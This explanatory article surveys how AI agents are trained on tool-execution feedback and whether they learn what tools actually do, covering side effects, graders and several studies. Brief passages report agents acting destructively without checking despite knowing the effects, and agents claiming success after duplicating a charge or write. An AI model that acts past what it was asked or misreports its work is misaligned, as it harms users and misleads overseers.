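# Does training on real tool execution teach AI agents what their tools do?

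## What does it mean for an agent to know what a tool does?

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software turns some of that text into actions. The model writes a request to run a function, a program runs the function, and the result goes back to the model, which then picks its next step. This request, known as a tool call, names a tool and supplies arguments in a fixed format. A call to cancel a meeting, for example, might contain the tool's name, the event's identifier and a short comment for the people invited. The tool may be a search engine, a command line, a database or an office calendar. Developers now train agents by letting them make tool calls and feeding back the results, but how much the agents learn about the tools from this is an open question.

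The software an agent acts on is its environment, which has a state, such as the events in a calendar or the files on a disk. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the agent's interaction with its environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The next state follows from a transition rule, $s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, but the agent reads only an observation, $o_t = O(s_t)$. A tool's effects are part of $P$, and they can differ greatly from what the agent reads about them through $O$. For example, a calendar service can send forty emails and return an empty response.

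A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including all the agent's calls and all the responses. A grader (a program or another model) decides whether the rollout completed the task. That decision can depend on what the grader checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

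The two main kinds of training are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example rollouts, usually good ones, and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, the grader scores them, and training makes the behaviour in the better-scoring rollouts more likely. Common algorithms compare several rollouts of the same task. A rollout's advantage is how much better it scored than the others, and this determines how strongly training reinforces it. Barber and Denain point out in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI that if every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison. An outcome reward is one that depends only on the grader's verdict at the end of a rollout. Both kinds of training can use execution feedback, which is the output, error or changed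 state that results from running a call.

### The parts of tool semantics

Developers usually describe a tool to a model with a schema, which gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts. Babu and Iyer (2026) argue in *Contract2Tool* that a schema covers how to call a tool but omits when the call is appropriate and what state it produces. They propose adding a contract that lists each tool's preconditions and effects, with a risk label. Describing actions by their preconditions and effects comes from classical planning, where the STRIPS system represented every action this way. For an agent, tool semantics includes these preconditions and effects, as well as what the tool returns, how it fails, and whether a caller can repeat or undo the call.

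Microsoft offers programmers a calendar tool, "cancel", that has all of these parts. Its preconditions are that the caller is the meeting's organizer and has permission to write to the calendar. It moves the event to the Deleted Items folder and sends the attendees a cancellation message, with the organizer's comment if there is one. It returns only the code "202 Accepted" and an empty body. Under the HTTP standard, that code means only that the server has accepted the request for processing, so the reply is not evidence that anyone has received a message.

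A tool's failures can be more informative than its successes. An attendee who tries to cancel a meeting gets the error "You need to be an organizer to cancel a meeting." An agent that reads this learns a precondition for using the tool, which is that the user must be an organizer. A timeout is worse because the agent gets no reply and can't tell whether the meeting was cancelled.

A tool is idempotent if calling it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as calling it once. An agent can't tell whether "cancel" is idempotent by looking at the calendar, because the event is gone after one call either way. It depends on whether a second call sends the attendees a second message, which Microsoft's reference page does not specify. The organizer may be able to undo the cancellation in part by recovering the event from the folder, but can't take back the message from twelve people who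 have read it.

Neighbouring tools with similar names can differ in these respects. Microsoft's *Delete event* describes a tool that removes an event from a calendar. Although this sounds private, the tool also sends attendees a cancellation message if the event is a meeting on the organizer's calendar, and it too returns an empty reply. Google's *Events* reference lists a parameter that lets the caller notify all guests, only those outside Google Calendar, or none. So an agent that learned how deletion works on one service holds a wrong belief about the other.

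A side effect is a change that a tool call makes beyond what the user asked for, so whether a change counts as one depends on the request. The cancellation message is part of what the user wanted if they meant to tell everybody, but it is an embarrassing side effect if they only wanted an old placeholder off the screen.

### Four types of effect

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) sort tools into types by what a call does to the world. They use these types in EffectWorld, a simulated office and shop where they train and test small models.

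| Effect | What a call does | In the office | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments and touches no state | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Estimate delivery |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | Find events | Look up an order |
| Write | Changes the state in a way that someone can correct later | Move an event | Add a product to the cart |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email | Place an order, which pays for it |

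Kovalenko and Redchych distinguish write tools from destructive ones by consequence, not by mechanism. Their destructive type covers removing data, reaching people and moving money. Email is therefore in the bottom row because other people read it, even though sending one only adds a message to the mailbox. By the same rule, the message alone makes "cancel" destructive, even if the event itself is recoverable.

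Whether a call can be repeated without further effect is separate from the type of effect it has. In EffectWorld, cancelling an order is destructive but idempotent, because a second call changes nothing. Creating a calendar event is only a write, but an agent that does it twice leaves a duplicate.

Other schemes classify tool effects differently. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider attach hints about its behaviour. Its *Class ToolAnnotations* page contrasts "destructive" updates with "only additive" ones, so a developer could reasonably mark an email tool as non-destructive, though another hint, for tools that deal with an open world of outside entities, would catch part of what that label misses. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) defines three modes, read, write and commit, and reserves "commit" for effects that are irreversible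 or reach beyond the caller's own scope, such as publishing content to every store. This is much closer to EffectWorld's distinction. It is also more useful for judging what an agent knows, because an agent that thinks sending an email is a harmless addition has misunderstood the tool, even if the tool is labelled non-destructive.

Labels can also be wrong or absent. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that a provider can mark a tool as read-only and still have it delete the user's files. Many providers attach no hints, in which case the standard assumes that the tool is destructive, unsafe to repeat and open to the outside world. Running a tool gives evidence that no label can, but that evidence is limited to what the agent observes. An agent that runs "cancel" a thousand times and gets only empty replies has no evidence of the emails unless it also checks a mailbox.

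### Valid calls, prediction, conduct and task success

"The agent knows how to use the calendar" can mean at least four things. It can mean that the agent can write a valid call, that it can predict the call's effects, that it takes those effects into account when it acts, or that it can complete the task. An agent can do some of these without the others. People probably conflate them when they talk about agents because a competent person tends to do all four.

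An agent can make a valid call without knowing everything the tool does. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) separates interface validity, where the arguments fit the declared format, from execution validity, where the call can actually run in the current state. If an attendee's agent calls "cancel" with correctly formatted arguments, the call has interface validity but returns an error. The organizer's agent can make a call that has both kinds of validity and cancel the meeting without knowing that this also sends messages.

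An agent that can predict what a tool will do may still fail to act on that prediction. Suppose an agent correctly says that cancelling a meeting notifies the attendees. The user then asks it to free up Thursday afternoon, and it cancels a meeting of twelve people without checking first. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports this pattern for dangerous actions. The agents were nearly perfect when asked whether a command that wipes a disk is dangerous. They failed more often when they had to recognise a danger in a concrete situation, and more often still when they had to act.

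In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) found a related gap between having information and acting on it. They tested models in a small file system where an agent must archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. The commands for locking and unlocking reply only "ok", and background events report that a file's lock has changed but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work out the current locks from the history. When the open model Qwen3-8B acted directly, 22.8% of its otherwise workable attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, the figure was about 2%. Giving the model an accurate table of the locks in place of its own reasoning did not reproduce the benefit. These are small models on a toy task, and stronger ones may do better, but the result is a reason not to infer how a model will act from its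 answers to questions.

Conversely, an agent can behave well without understanding what its tools do. An agent that asks for confirmation before every call will never cancel a meeting without permission, even if it knows nothing about meetings. One that has learned to ask only before using tools with "delete" in their names will behave well with those tools, but it won't ask before using one named "cancel".

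Network failures provide another example. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied agents whose writes time out, so that a retry may charge a customer twice. Some services accept an idempotency key, a unique label for a request, and carry out requests with the same key at most once. An agent that always attaches a key and reuses it when retrying can act safely without finding out whether its first request went through. When Li offered keys on every write, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

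Timeouts also limit what we should expect from prediction. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, points out that if a completed request and a lost one produce the same observation but call for different next steps, reasoning cannot guarantee that the agent chooses the right one. Li's results support this. Frontier models duplicated a write in only 0.5% of episodes when they could check what had happened. When the original request was still in transit, the same check found nothing, the models tried again, and they produced a duplicate in 56% of episodes. Li proves that checking before retrying cannot avoid this problem unless the agent knows how long a request may stay in transit. Even an agent that understood perfectly what "cancel" does would therefore be unsure, after a timeout, whether the meeting had been cancelled, and it should respond to that uncertainty by, for example,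 waiting or asking someone.

Finally, an agent can succeed at a task without knowing most of what its tool does. Suppose the user wants an event deleted from the organizer's calendar without the attendees being notified, and the grader checks only that the event is gone. If the agent deletes the event and the tool notifies the attendees, the rollout still passes. Li scores task success and exactly-once success separately for this sort of reason, because a run that charges a customer twice can meet every goal of the task, and a later refund doesn't change the fact that the customer paid twice. The agents usually missed such errors too, reporting the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect.

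An agent can also understand a tool and act correctly, yet be scored as a failure. For example, an attendee might ask an agent to cancel a meeting that somebody else organizes. The agent predicts the error, explains that only the organizer can cancel, and offers to draft a note to that person. A grader that checks only the calendar records a failure because the meeting is still there. Wang avoids this by scoring separately whether a run reached the requested state and whether it was correct under the task's policy, so a safe refusal can count as correct.

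An outcome reward depends only on task success. If the grader checks only the calendar, a rollout gets the same reward whether or not the agent foresaw the emails. Execution feedback contains more information than the reward, including errors such as the one an attendee gets, but it also includes the empty reply that follows a dozen emails. Which of the four does training on execution feedback improve: valid calls, prediction, conduct or task success?

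## How are agents trained on the results of real tool calls?

Which of the four improves depends on how an agent's experience with a tool changes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers build an environment that they can reset, write tasks and graders for it, and have a model attempt each task, usually several times. They then keep or reward the attempts that pass, and update the model to make similar behaviour more likely.

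Early systems had only some of these steps. In 2023 Schick and colleagues trained Toolformer by inserting calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools into ordinary text, running them, and keeping the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict. None of those tools changed anything in the world. Later that year Qin and colleagues built ToolLLM by fine-tuning a model on example calls to more than 16,000 web services. Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* that ToolLLM's dataset lacked the changing states and long interactions of a true environment. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models to write code. A model could revise its program after reading the results of public tests, and earned its reward if the last version also passed private tests.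 Their larger model's solve rate on competition problems rose from 27.5% to 40.1%. The trained models repaired fewer errors when the feedback was replaced with results from an unrelated program, so they had learned to use what the tests returned. Developers now mostly start with supervised fine-tuning, then use reinforcement learning in environments whose state persists from one call to the next.

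### Environments and tasks

Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, so every attempt has to start from the same state. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone between attempts. "Real" tool calls in training therefore usually run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software where the calls execute but no outsider receives anything. Developers sometimes exclude calls even from the sandbox. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes turning workflows contributed by users into training tasks after removing those that involved external transactions. This is sensible, but it gives agents little practice with some of the calls whose effects matter most.

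Du and colleagues generate their environments, called CodeGym, from programming problems. In one problem, the goal is to find the number in a sorted list closest to a target. In the CodeGym version, the agent can't see the list. It has one tool that returns the list's length and the target, another that returns the element at a given position, and a third that submits an answer. A language model converts each problem, then writes ten programs that try to solve the new environment through its tools. Du and colleagues keep the environment only if at least one program passes every test. They also drop tasks that need fewer than 10 calls or more than 256, and tasks that a mid-sized model already solves more than a quarter of the time. This leaves more than 80,000 task configurations in 13,000 environments, averaging 6.5 tools and 44 steps.

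An environment's design also affects what an agent can learn about failure. CodeGym's server runs each call on a copy of the state and saves the new state only if the call finishes in time. A call that times out therefore changes nothing and is always safe to repeat. An agent that learned this in CodeGym might repeat a call to a slow payment service after a timeout and charge a customer twice, which is the error Li studied.

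The number of tasks is a poor indicator of the variety of environments. Among the public collections the Intern-S2-Preview team used, one has 80,000 terminal tasks in 8 environments, and another has 32,100 software tasks in 32,075 environments.

### Imitating good rollouts or rewarding them

For supervised fine-tuning, developers usually take rollouts from a stronger model or an earlier version of their own model, and throw out the bad ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection did this for its model Beam. Reflection kept a rollout from its own tool-use tasks only if the rollout earned the full reward, fitted in 64,000 tokens and passed several further checks. For example, every call had to name a known tool and match its schema, and a judge model checked that the facts the agent reported came from the tools' outputs.

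Filtering this data by execution may do little to improve it. A team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou fine-tuned a model on about 66,000 software-engineering examples and found that removing the ones whose patches failed the tests made a negligible difference (*Klear-AgentForge*, 2025). Perhaps the model was mainly learning how to search a repository and format an edit, which a failed rollout shows about as well as a successful one.

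For programming contests, the Klear team took wrong answers from the model it meant to train. It put each one into a prompt with the resulting error message, then trained the model on a stronger model's successful correction. The training examples therefore show how to respond to the model's own errors.

In reinforcement learning the model has to find the corrections itself, and its failures count against it. If $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ in a group of attempts at one task, a common formula for its advantage is

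$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the model's choices in the two successful rollouts more likely and its choices in the other six less likely. In the usual version, every choice in a rollout gets the same advantage, so an agent that cancels the right meeting after a pointless search gets credit for the search too.

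Du and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters. Before training, the model succeeded 30.1% of the time on CodeGym environments held out from training. Imitating 10,000 reference solutions raised this to 65.6%, imitating 10,000 successful rollouts from a stronger model raised it to 75.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 81.0%. Differences were smaller on outside benchmarks, where the model initially averaged 42.3. Imitating the reference solutions lowered that average by a point, while imitating the stronger model raised it by 5.6 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 7.3. Imitating the stronger model therefore produced about three quarters of reinforcement learning's gain on the outside benchmarks, which supports a weaker claim than Du and colleagues' conclusion that generalization requires active learning.

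The two methods differ more in what they do to behaviour that the grader ignores. Supervised fine-tuning copies whatever is in the examples, including habits that had no effect on the grade. The Beam report gives an approximate equation for what reinforcement learning does to a single behaviour. Let $\pi$ be the share of rollouts that contain it, $L$ the log-odds of that share, and $g$ the number of standard deviations by which those rollouts outscore the others. Then

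$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training setup. A behaviour spreads if $g$ is positive and dies out if $g$ is negative. If $g$ is near zero, it stays about as common as supervised fine-tuning left it. Reflection fitted the constant on one run, and a companion equation for the reward then predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

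Suppose that in 10% of its rollouts, an agent looks up who is invited before it cancels a meeting. If the grader checks only that the event is gone, the lookup adds no reward, and by this equation the agent will keep doing it about 10% of the time. Reflection also penalized long responses when it trained Beam on agentic tasks. A penalty like that would slowly eliminate the lookup, because the extra call uses tokens.

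### Which tokens the model learns from

A rollout is stored as one long sequence of tokens, in which the model's own text alternates with the tools' responses. The model reads all of it, but training normally uses only the part that the model wrote. *Selective Rollout* (2026) gives the loss for one rollout, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -A \sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}} \log p_\theta(\tau_t \mid \tau_{<t}),$$

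where $A$ is the advantage, $\tau_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of positions that hold the model's own tokens. The tool's responses are missing from the sum. Developers call this masking.

*RetroAgent* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to plan how to make a molecule from chemicals a laboratory can buy, using tools that propose reactions and add them to a search graph. In this training, "only agent tokens are trainable, while tool observations are masked." The same rule applies in much larger projects, including the 397-billion-parameter *Intern-S2-Preview* model.

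*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains agents to query databases, explains that without masking, the model would learn to reproduce the rows a query returned and so memorize the contents of particular databases. The model also didn't choose the tokens in a tool's output, so rewarding or punishing it for them makes no sense. *Selective Rollout* reports that unexpected output from the environment can also destabilize training. *Search-R1* (2025), an early system for training models to use a search engine, compared training with and without masking on a model with 7 billion parameters, and the masked version consistently did better.

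The drawback is that the model is never directly trained to predict what a tool will do. A tool's effects change the weights only by affecting which actions earn a reward. When the agent calls "cancel" and reads "202 Accepted", for example, training can make that call more or less likely and change what the agent does after reading the reply. But the loss doesn't depend on whether the agent expected the reply, or the emails that the reply doesn't mention.

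The model could still learn to predict results indirectly, because its own tokens include its reasoning. For example, an agent might write "this will notify twelve people" before a call. If rollouts with such predictions score better, training will reinforce the predictions whether or not they are true, because the reward goes to the rollout as a whole.

A good environment can also reduce an agent's need to predict what its calls will do. When RetroAgent's agent adds a reaction, the software works out and reports which molecules now have a complete route. Zhu and colleagues designed the software to do this so that the agent can concentrate on strategy. An agent trained this way may become very good at using the tool without being able to predict what a call will change.

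Standard supervised fine-tuning on rollouts also masks the tool responses, so the model isn't trained to predict them. This may even make its predictions worse. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Mask the Environment* that fine-tuning on actions alone made a model worse at predicting terminal output.

### What graders can detect

With the tool responses masked, the grader largely determines which of a tool's effects can influence training. The table shows how five common kinds of grader would treat an agent that does its task but also sends an unwanted email.

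| Grader | What it examines | Does it catch the email? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | How the finished program behaves when it runs | Only if a test looks for it |
| State hash | A fingerprint of the whole recorded state at the end | Yes, if the record includes sent mail |
| Programmatic rules | Selected facts about the final state | Only if a rule covers it |
| Rubric | The log, files or state that a judge model receives | Only if a criterion covers it and the judge has the evidence |
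| Answer matching | The agent's final answer | No |

Unit tests are the usual way to grade software tasks. For Beam, Reflection required that the tests fail on the original repository and pass with a reference solution applied. It then graded each agent's patch in a separate, clean environment so that the agent couldn't tamper with the tests. But this also hides whatever else the agent did in its own sandbox. If it deleted an unrelated folder there, the tests would still pass.

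A state hash is stricter about extra changes. The grader computes a short code from the entire final state and compares it with the code for the correct state, so one unexpected record fails the rollout. The hash can't detect anything outside the recorded state, or a change that the agent made and then fully reversed. *Anchor* (2026) instead grades agents in the business software Odoo by checking the final state against a list of rules, ignoring how the agent got there. One rule fails an agent for placing a purchase order that the task forbids. Someone had to anticipate that mistake to write the rule, whereas a hash of the same records would have caught the order anyway.

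When a task has no single correct final state, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language, and a model judges whether the agent met each one. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares four judging systems on 2,464 criteria from investment-banking tasks that human bankers had also judged. AutoRubric reads the log of the agent's calls but can't open the files the agent produced. Archipelago receives a list of changed files with their extracted text. Gandalf, the paper's own system, has read-only access to the agent's environment, so it can open a spreadsheet and inspect the formulas. Gandalf scored highest, at 0.864 on a scale where 1 means finding every unmet criterion with no false alarms. It also scored highest on a set of personal-productivity tasks, though AutoRubric came closer to it there than on the banking tasks.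 This is probably because a log is good evidence of work that consists of tool calls but poor evidence of what a spreadsheet contains.

Even a log of tool calls can omit important effects. A judge that receives only the empty reply to "cancel" will miss the emails, just as the agent does, unless it already has information about what the tool does. Giving the judge the state before and after the rollout helps. *Veritas* (2026) describes graders for τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. These graders receive all the messages and both versions of the database, so they could in principle check every change to the database, including changes that nobody requested.

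Grading only the final answer suits tools that only read data. For Beam's web-search tasks, the grader checked for an exact match with the reference answer, rejected answers that were much too long, and passed the rest to a judge model. CodeGym also compares the final answer with the correct one. In both cases, anything the agent changed along the way would not affect its grade.

Some developers reward the calls themselves, because success at the end of a long rollout is rare. For tasks with a known sequence of calls, the Klear team rewarded each call whose tool name and arguments all exactly matched the reference. Zhu and colleagues gave 1 point for a complete chemical route, minus penalties for long or costly searches, and −1 for a failure. They also subtracted 0.05 for each turn with a tool error and gave −1.5 to a rollout with no valid call. These rewards directly train agents to make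 valid calls, the first of the four abilities, but an agent can earn them by learning which call comes next without learning what that call changes.

### Scale and gains in current training

Beam shows how large this training has become. Reflection's main reinforcement-learning run produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, on nearly a million tasks in areas such as software engineering, terminal use and mathematics. Its general tool-use tasks covered 1,107 different tools, with an average of 61.9 available per task. Most of these tasks were conversations with a simulated user, averaging about 30 tool calls. In half the cases, the agent saw every tool's full schema from the start. In the other half, it got only three tools, which let it list the available tools, read a tool's description and call a tool, so it had to look up a tool before using it.

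Reflection used those tool-use tasks to train a separate "alignment" version of the model, then combined it with the agentic version by training a final model on guidance from both. That final model scores 80.8% on MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on real Model Context Protocol servers, and 36.1% on a banking test where the agent must apply a bank's rules while using the bank's tools. These scores reflect all of Beam's training, so they don't isolate the contribution of the 1,107 tools. Beam's progress during the agentic run is more informative. Between 27% and 83% of the way through, its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1% to 57.9%, although the run had not yet included any search tasks. Beam had seen some search tasks during supervised fine-tuning, but this improvement must have come from practice on other tasks.

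Klear-AgentForge is much smaller, at 8 billion parameters, and its results show the effect of each training stage more clearly. The team fine-tuned the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on about 2.4 billion tokens, applied reinforcement learning separately for different kinds of task, and merged the resulting models.

| Test | Qwen3-8B as released | Klear after supervised fine-tuning | Final Klear model |
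|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 35.7% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| τ-bench, airline | 12.0% | 32.0% | 41.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8.0% | 38.2% | 39.4% |

In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer and succeeds if the final database exactly matches the correct one. SWE-bench Verified runs tests on patches the agent writes for real software. The first column shows Alibaba's own trained version of the model with its reasoning mode off, so it is a competing model rather than a true starting point. Most of the lead over it existed before reinforcement learning began, and only the airline test improved much afterwards, by 9.5 points.

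CodeGym is the most informative of the three about unfamiliar tools, because Du and colleagues trained models only on tools derived from programming problems and then tested them on airline, retail and simulated household tasks. Their 32-billion-parameter model improved from 26.8% to 31.2% on τ-bench's airline tasks and from 41.4% to 54.4% on its retail tasks. In the household text game ALFWorld, it improved from 66.8% to 80.8%. Gains were less consistent at other sizes. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a point on τ²-bench, and the smallest model often repeated a failed call with the same arguments.

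Agents trained in CodeGym changed an airline's database correctly more often than before. Du and colleagues examined the rollouts and attribute the improvement to better planning, since the trained agents more often laid out the steps of a task before acting. This explanation fits the training, because CodeGym's grader rewarded correct answers and none of its tools could book a flight or refund a purchase. The agents therefore can't have learned from CodeGym what the airline's tools do.

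## Do gains from reinforcement learning show that agents learned the tools?

A higher score after training is weak evidence that an agent has learned what its tools do, as the CodeGym agents' gains on airline tasks show. Several other changes can raise the score. The model may reason better, which would help even with the tools switched off. It may format its calls more reliably, so that fewer fail before they run. It may call a tool more often, or make fewer calls that mislead it. It may also do more often what it could already do. An agent that cancels the right meeting in three attempts out of ten already has the knowledge the task needs, and training that raises this to nine out of ten may not add any knowledge.

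Researchers have tried to tell these causes apart by taking the tool away, counting successes over many attempts, changing the format of the calls, and comparing how agents behave before and after training.

### Taking the tool away

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two models that answer questions about images. The models' only tool, crop-and-zoom, returns an enlarged view of a region of the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had no earlier training with this tool, while Qwen3-VL-8B did. The reinforcement learning used about 15,000 questions, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. At 21 points during training, the researchers tested each model on six benchmarks, with and without the tool.

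Let $A_{\text{w}}(t)$ be a model's accuracy with the tool at time $t$, $A_{\text{wo}}(t)$ its accuracy without the tool, and $G(t) = A_{\text{w}}(t) - A_{\text{wo}}(t)$ the tool's advantage. The gain in accuracy with the tool then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{w}}(t) - A_{\text{w}}(0) = \underbrace{A_{\text{wo}}(t) - A_{\text{wo}}(0)}_{\text{the model itself}} + \underbrace{G(t) - G(0)}_{\text{the tool}}$$

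Suppose a model improves from 50% to 65% with the tool and from 48% to 60% without it. Twelve of the fifteen points gained with the tool come from the model itself. The other three come from the tool, whose advantage grows from two points to five.

Ma and colleagues added up the absolute size of each part over all of training. The tool's part made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. These percentages count negative changes as well as positive ones, so they aren't shares of the improvement. For Qwen3-VL the tool's part was negative, because accuracy without the tool rose faster than accuracy with it. The model kept getting better at using the tool's output or at doing without it, but the tool made less and less difference.

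A second experiment supports the split. Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool, then tested the models trained each way without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4% accuracy after training without the tool and 63.6% after training with it. Qwen3-VL reached 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. So the models didn't need the tool for the largest part of the gain, which was an improvement in answering questions about images.

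To explain the tool's part, Ma and colleagues sorted every question by what changed when the model had access to the tool.

| | Model calls the tool | Model doesn't call it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the tool, right with access to it | Call gain | Schema gain |
| Right without the tool, wrong with access to it | Call harm | Schema harm |

The tool's advantage $G$ is the sum of the two gains minus the two harms. The right-hand column covers cases where the model doesn't call the tool. The tool can still affect accuracy in these cases because its description is in the prompt and can distract the model. Showing the description while forbidding calls lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and by 13.0 points for Qwen3-VL.

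Each of the four terms is a product of three probabilities. For call gain, it is

$$P(\text{fail}) \times P(\text{call} \mid \text{fail}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{call}, \text{fail}),$$

where "fail" means that the model gets the question wrong without the tool. The three factors are how many such questions there are, how often the model calls the tool on them, and how often the call helps.

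During training, the harms fell steadily in both models. Qwen2.5-VL mostly stopped being distracted by the tool's description, and Qwen3-VL mostly stopped making calls that spoiled answers it would have got right. Call gain levelled off early in Qwen2.5-VL and declined throughout in Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues therefore conclude that the models learned to coexist safely with the tool but did not master it.

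One objection is that call gain was bound to suffer as the models improved, because the questions they still failed without the tool were fewer and harder. Ma and colleagues checked this by following the questions that each model had failed at the start. Calls on these questions became much more successful, but some of that success isn't due to the tool, because the models had since learned to answer some of the questions without it. Calls improved little on the questions that the models still failed without the tool at the end. This second measure is strict, since it leaves out every question on which practice had already helped, so the true improvement probably lies between the two.

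The remaining failures suggest that the model still had plenty to learn. Ma and colleagues looked at 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool, both before and after training, and still failed when the tool was available. The model never called the tool in 271 of them. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 of these and judged that the model should have called it in 82. In the 99 questions where the model did call the tool, it cropped the wrong region in 52 and cropped the right region but answered wrongly in 37. In the other 10, the target was still too hard to make out. Adding a reward for calling the tool mainly changed how often the model called it.

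When a call rescued an answer, human judges and a judge model agreed that the crop made sense in 93.0% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 63.4% for Qwen2.5-VL. This is some evidence that the models knew what the tool returns. However, crop-and-zoom is a pure tool, so a model can only learn when to call it, where to point it and how to read the result. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether similar training teaches an agent about side effects, such as the emails sent when it cancels a meeting.

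Xu and Wang (2026) found a similar result with a calculator in *Learning to Use Tools*. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt from 35.8% to 56.6% with a calculator, and the same amount of training raised it from 26.4% to 50.6% without one. The calculator's advantage shrank from 9.4 percentage points to 6.0. This comparison is rougher than Ma and colleagues', because the two versions started from different supervised fine-tuning. A better algorithm raised the calculator version to 66.0% in the same number of training steps, but Xu and Wang did not try that algorithm without the calculator.

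Reinforcement learning also raised the number of calculator calls from below one per attempt to about one. Xu and Wang take this as a sign that the model learned to use the calculator where it helps, but their own example doesn't clearly support this. Given 99, 11, 46 and 48 and a target of 44, the model worked out without the calculator that 99 − 11 = 88, 48 − 46 = 2 and 88 / 2 = 44, then called the calculator to confirm the result. Many of the supervised examples had already taught it to finish with a confirming call.

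### New abilities or more reliable ones

Training can also make a model succeed more often at tasks it could already do. In Xu and Wang's best run, the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt rose by 30 points, but the share solved at least once in sixteen attempts rose only from 73.7% to 76.6%. Before training, the model could already solve most of the puzzles that the trained model could, but it needed more tries.

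Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, asked whether this holds for agents that use tools over several steps. They define PASS@$(k,T)$ as the probability that an agent solves a problem at least once in $k$ independent attempts, with at most $T$ rounds of tool use in each. If $c$ out of $n$ recorded attempts succeed at depth $T$, they estimate it as

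$$\text{PASS@}(k,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If a gain at $k=1$ vanishes at large $k$, the agent has become more reliable, while a gain that remains at large $k$ suggests that it can solve new problems. Varying $T$ shows how much the agent benefits from more rounds with the tool. Repeated attempts can't replace those rounds if a second search depends on the result of the first.

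Zhai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one tool, a search over ten paragraphs for each question. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning on expert rollouts, using the same 200 questions. The test had 100 problems in each of three categories: mathematics without the tool, questions that needed two independent searches (such as comparing two people), and questions that needed two searches in sequence (such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality). The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search where the tool was available.

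| Category | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Sequential searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On sequential searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved five problems that the untrained model had not, and failed one that it had solved. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved three new problems and failed seven it had previously solved. On a single attempt, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 33.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 36.3%. It overtook the untrained model at about four attempts, and its lead then grew. Researchers have found the opposite in mathematics, where the gap closes as attempts increase. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent new capabilities.

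The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If training had no effect and six problems switched between solved and unsolved by chance, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on search questions also added five mathematics problems, so these counts can change by that much for no obvious reason. The difference between the two kinds of training is better supported. Only the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve nine of the sequential problems, and only the fine-tuned model could solve one other. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time.

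Zhai and colleagues' own explanation also weakens the claim that training added new capabilities. They find that reinforcement learning shifts probability towards strategies the untrained model already had. If so, the untrained model could have solved the five new problems with enough attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing 64 attempts in a row.

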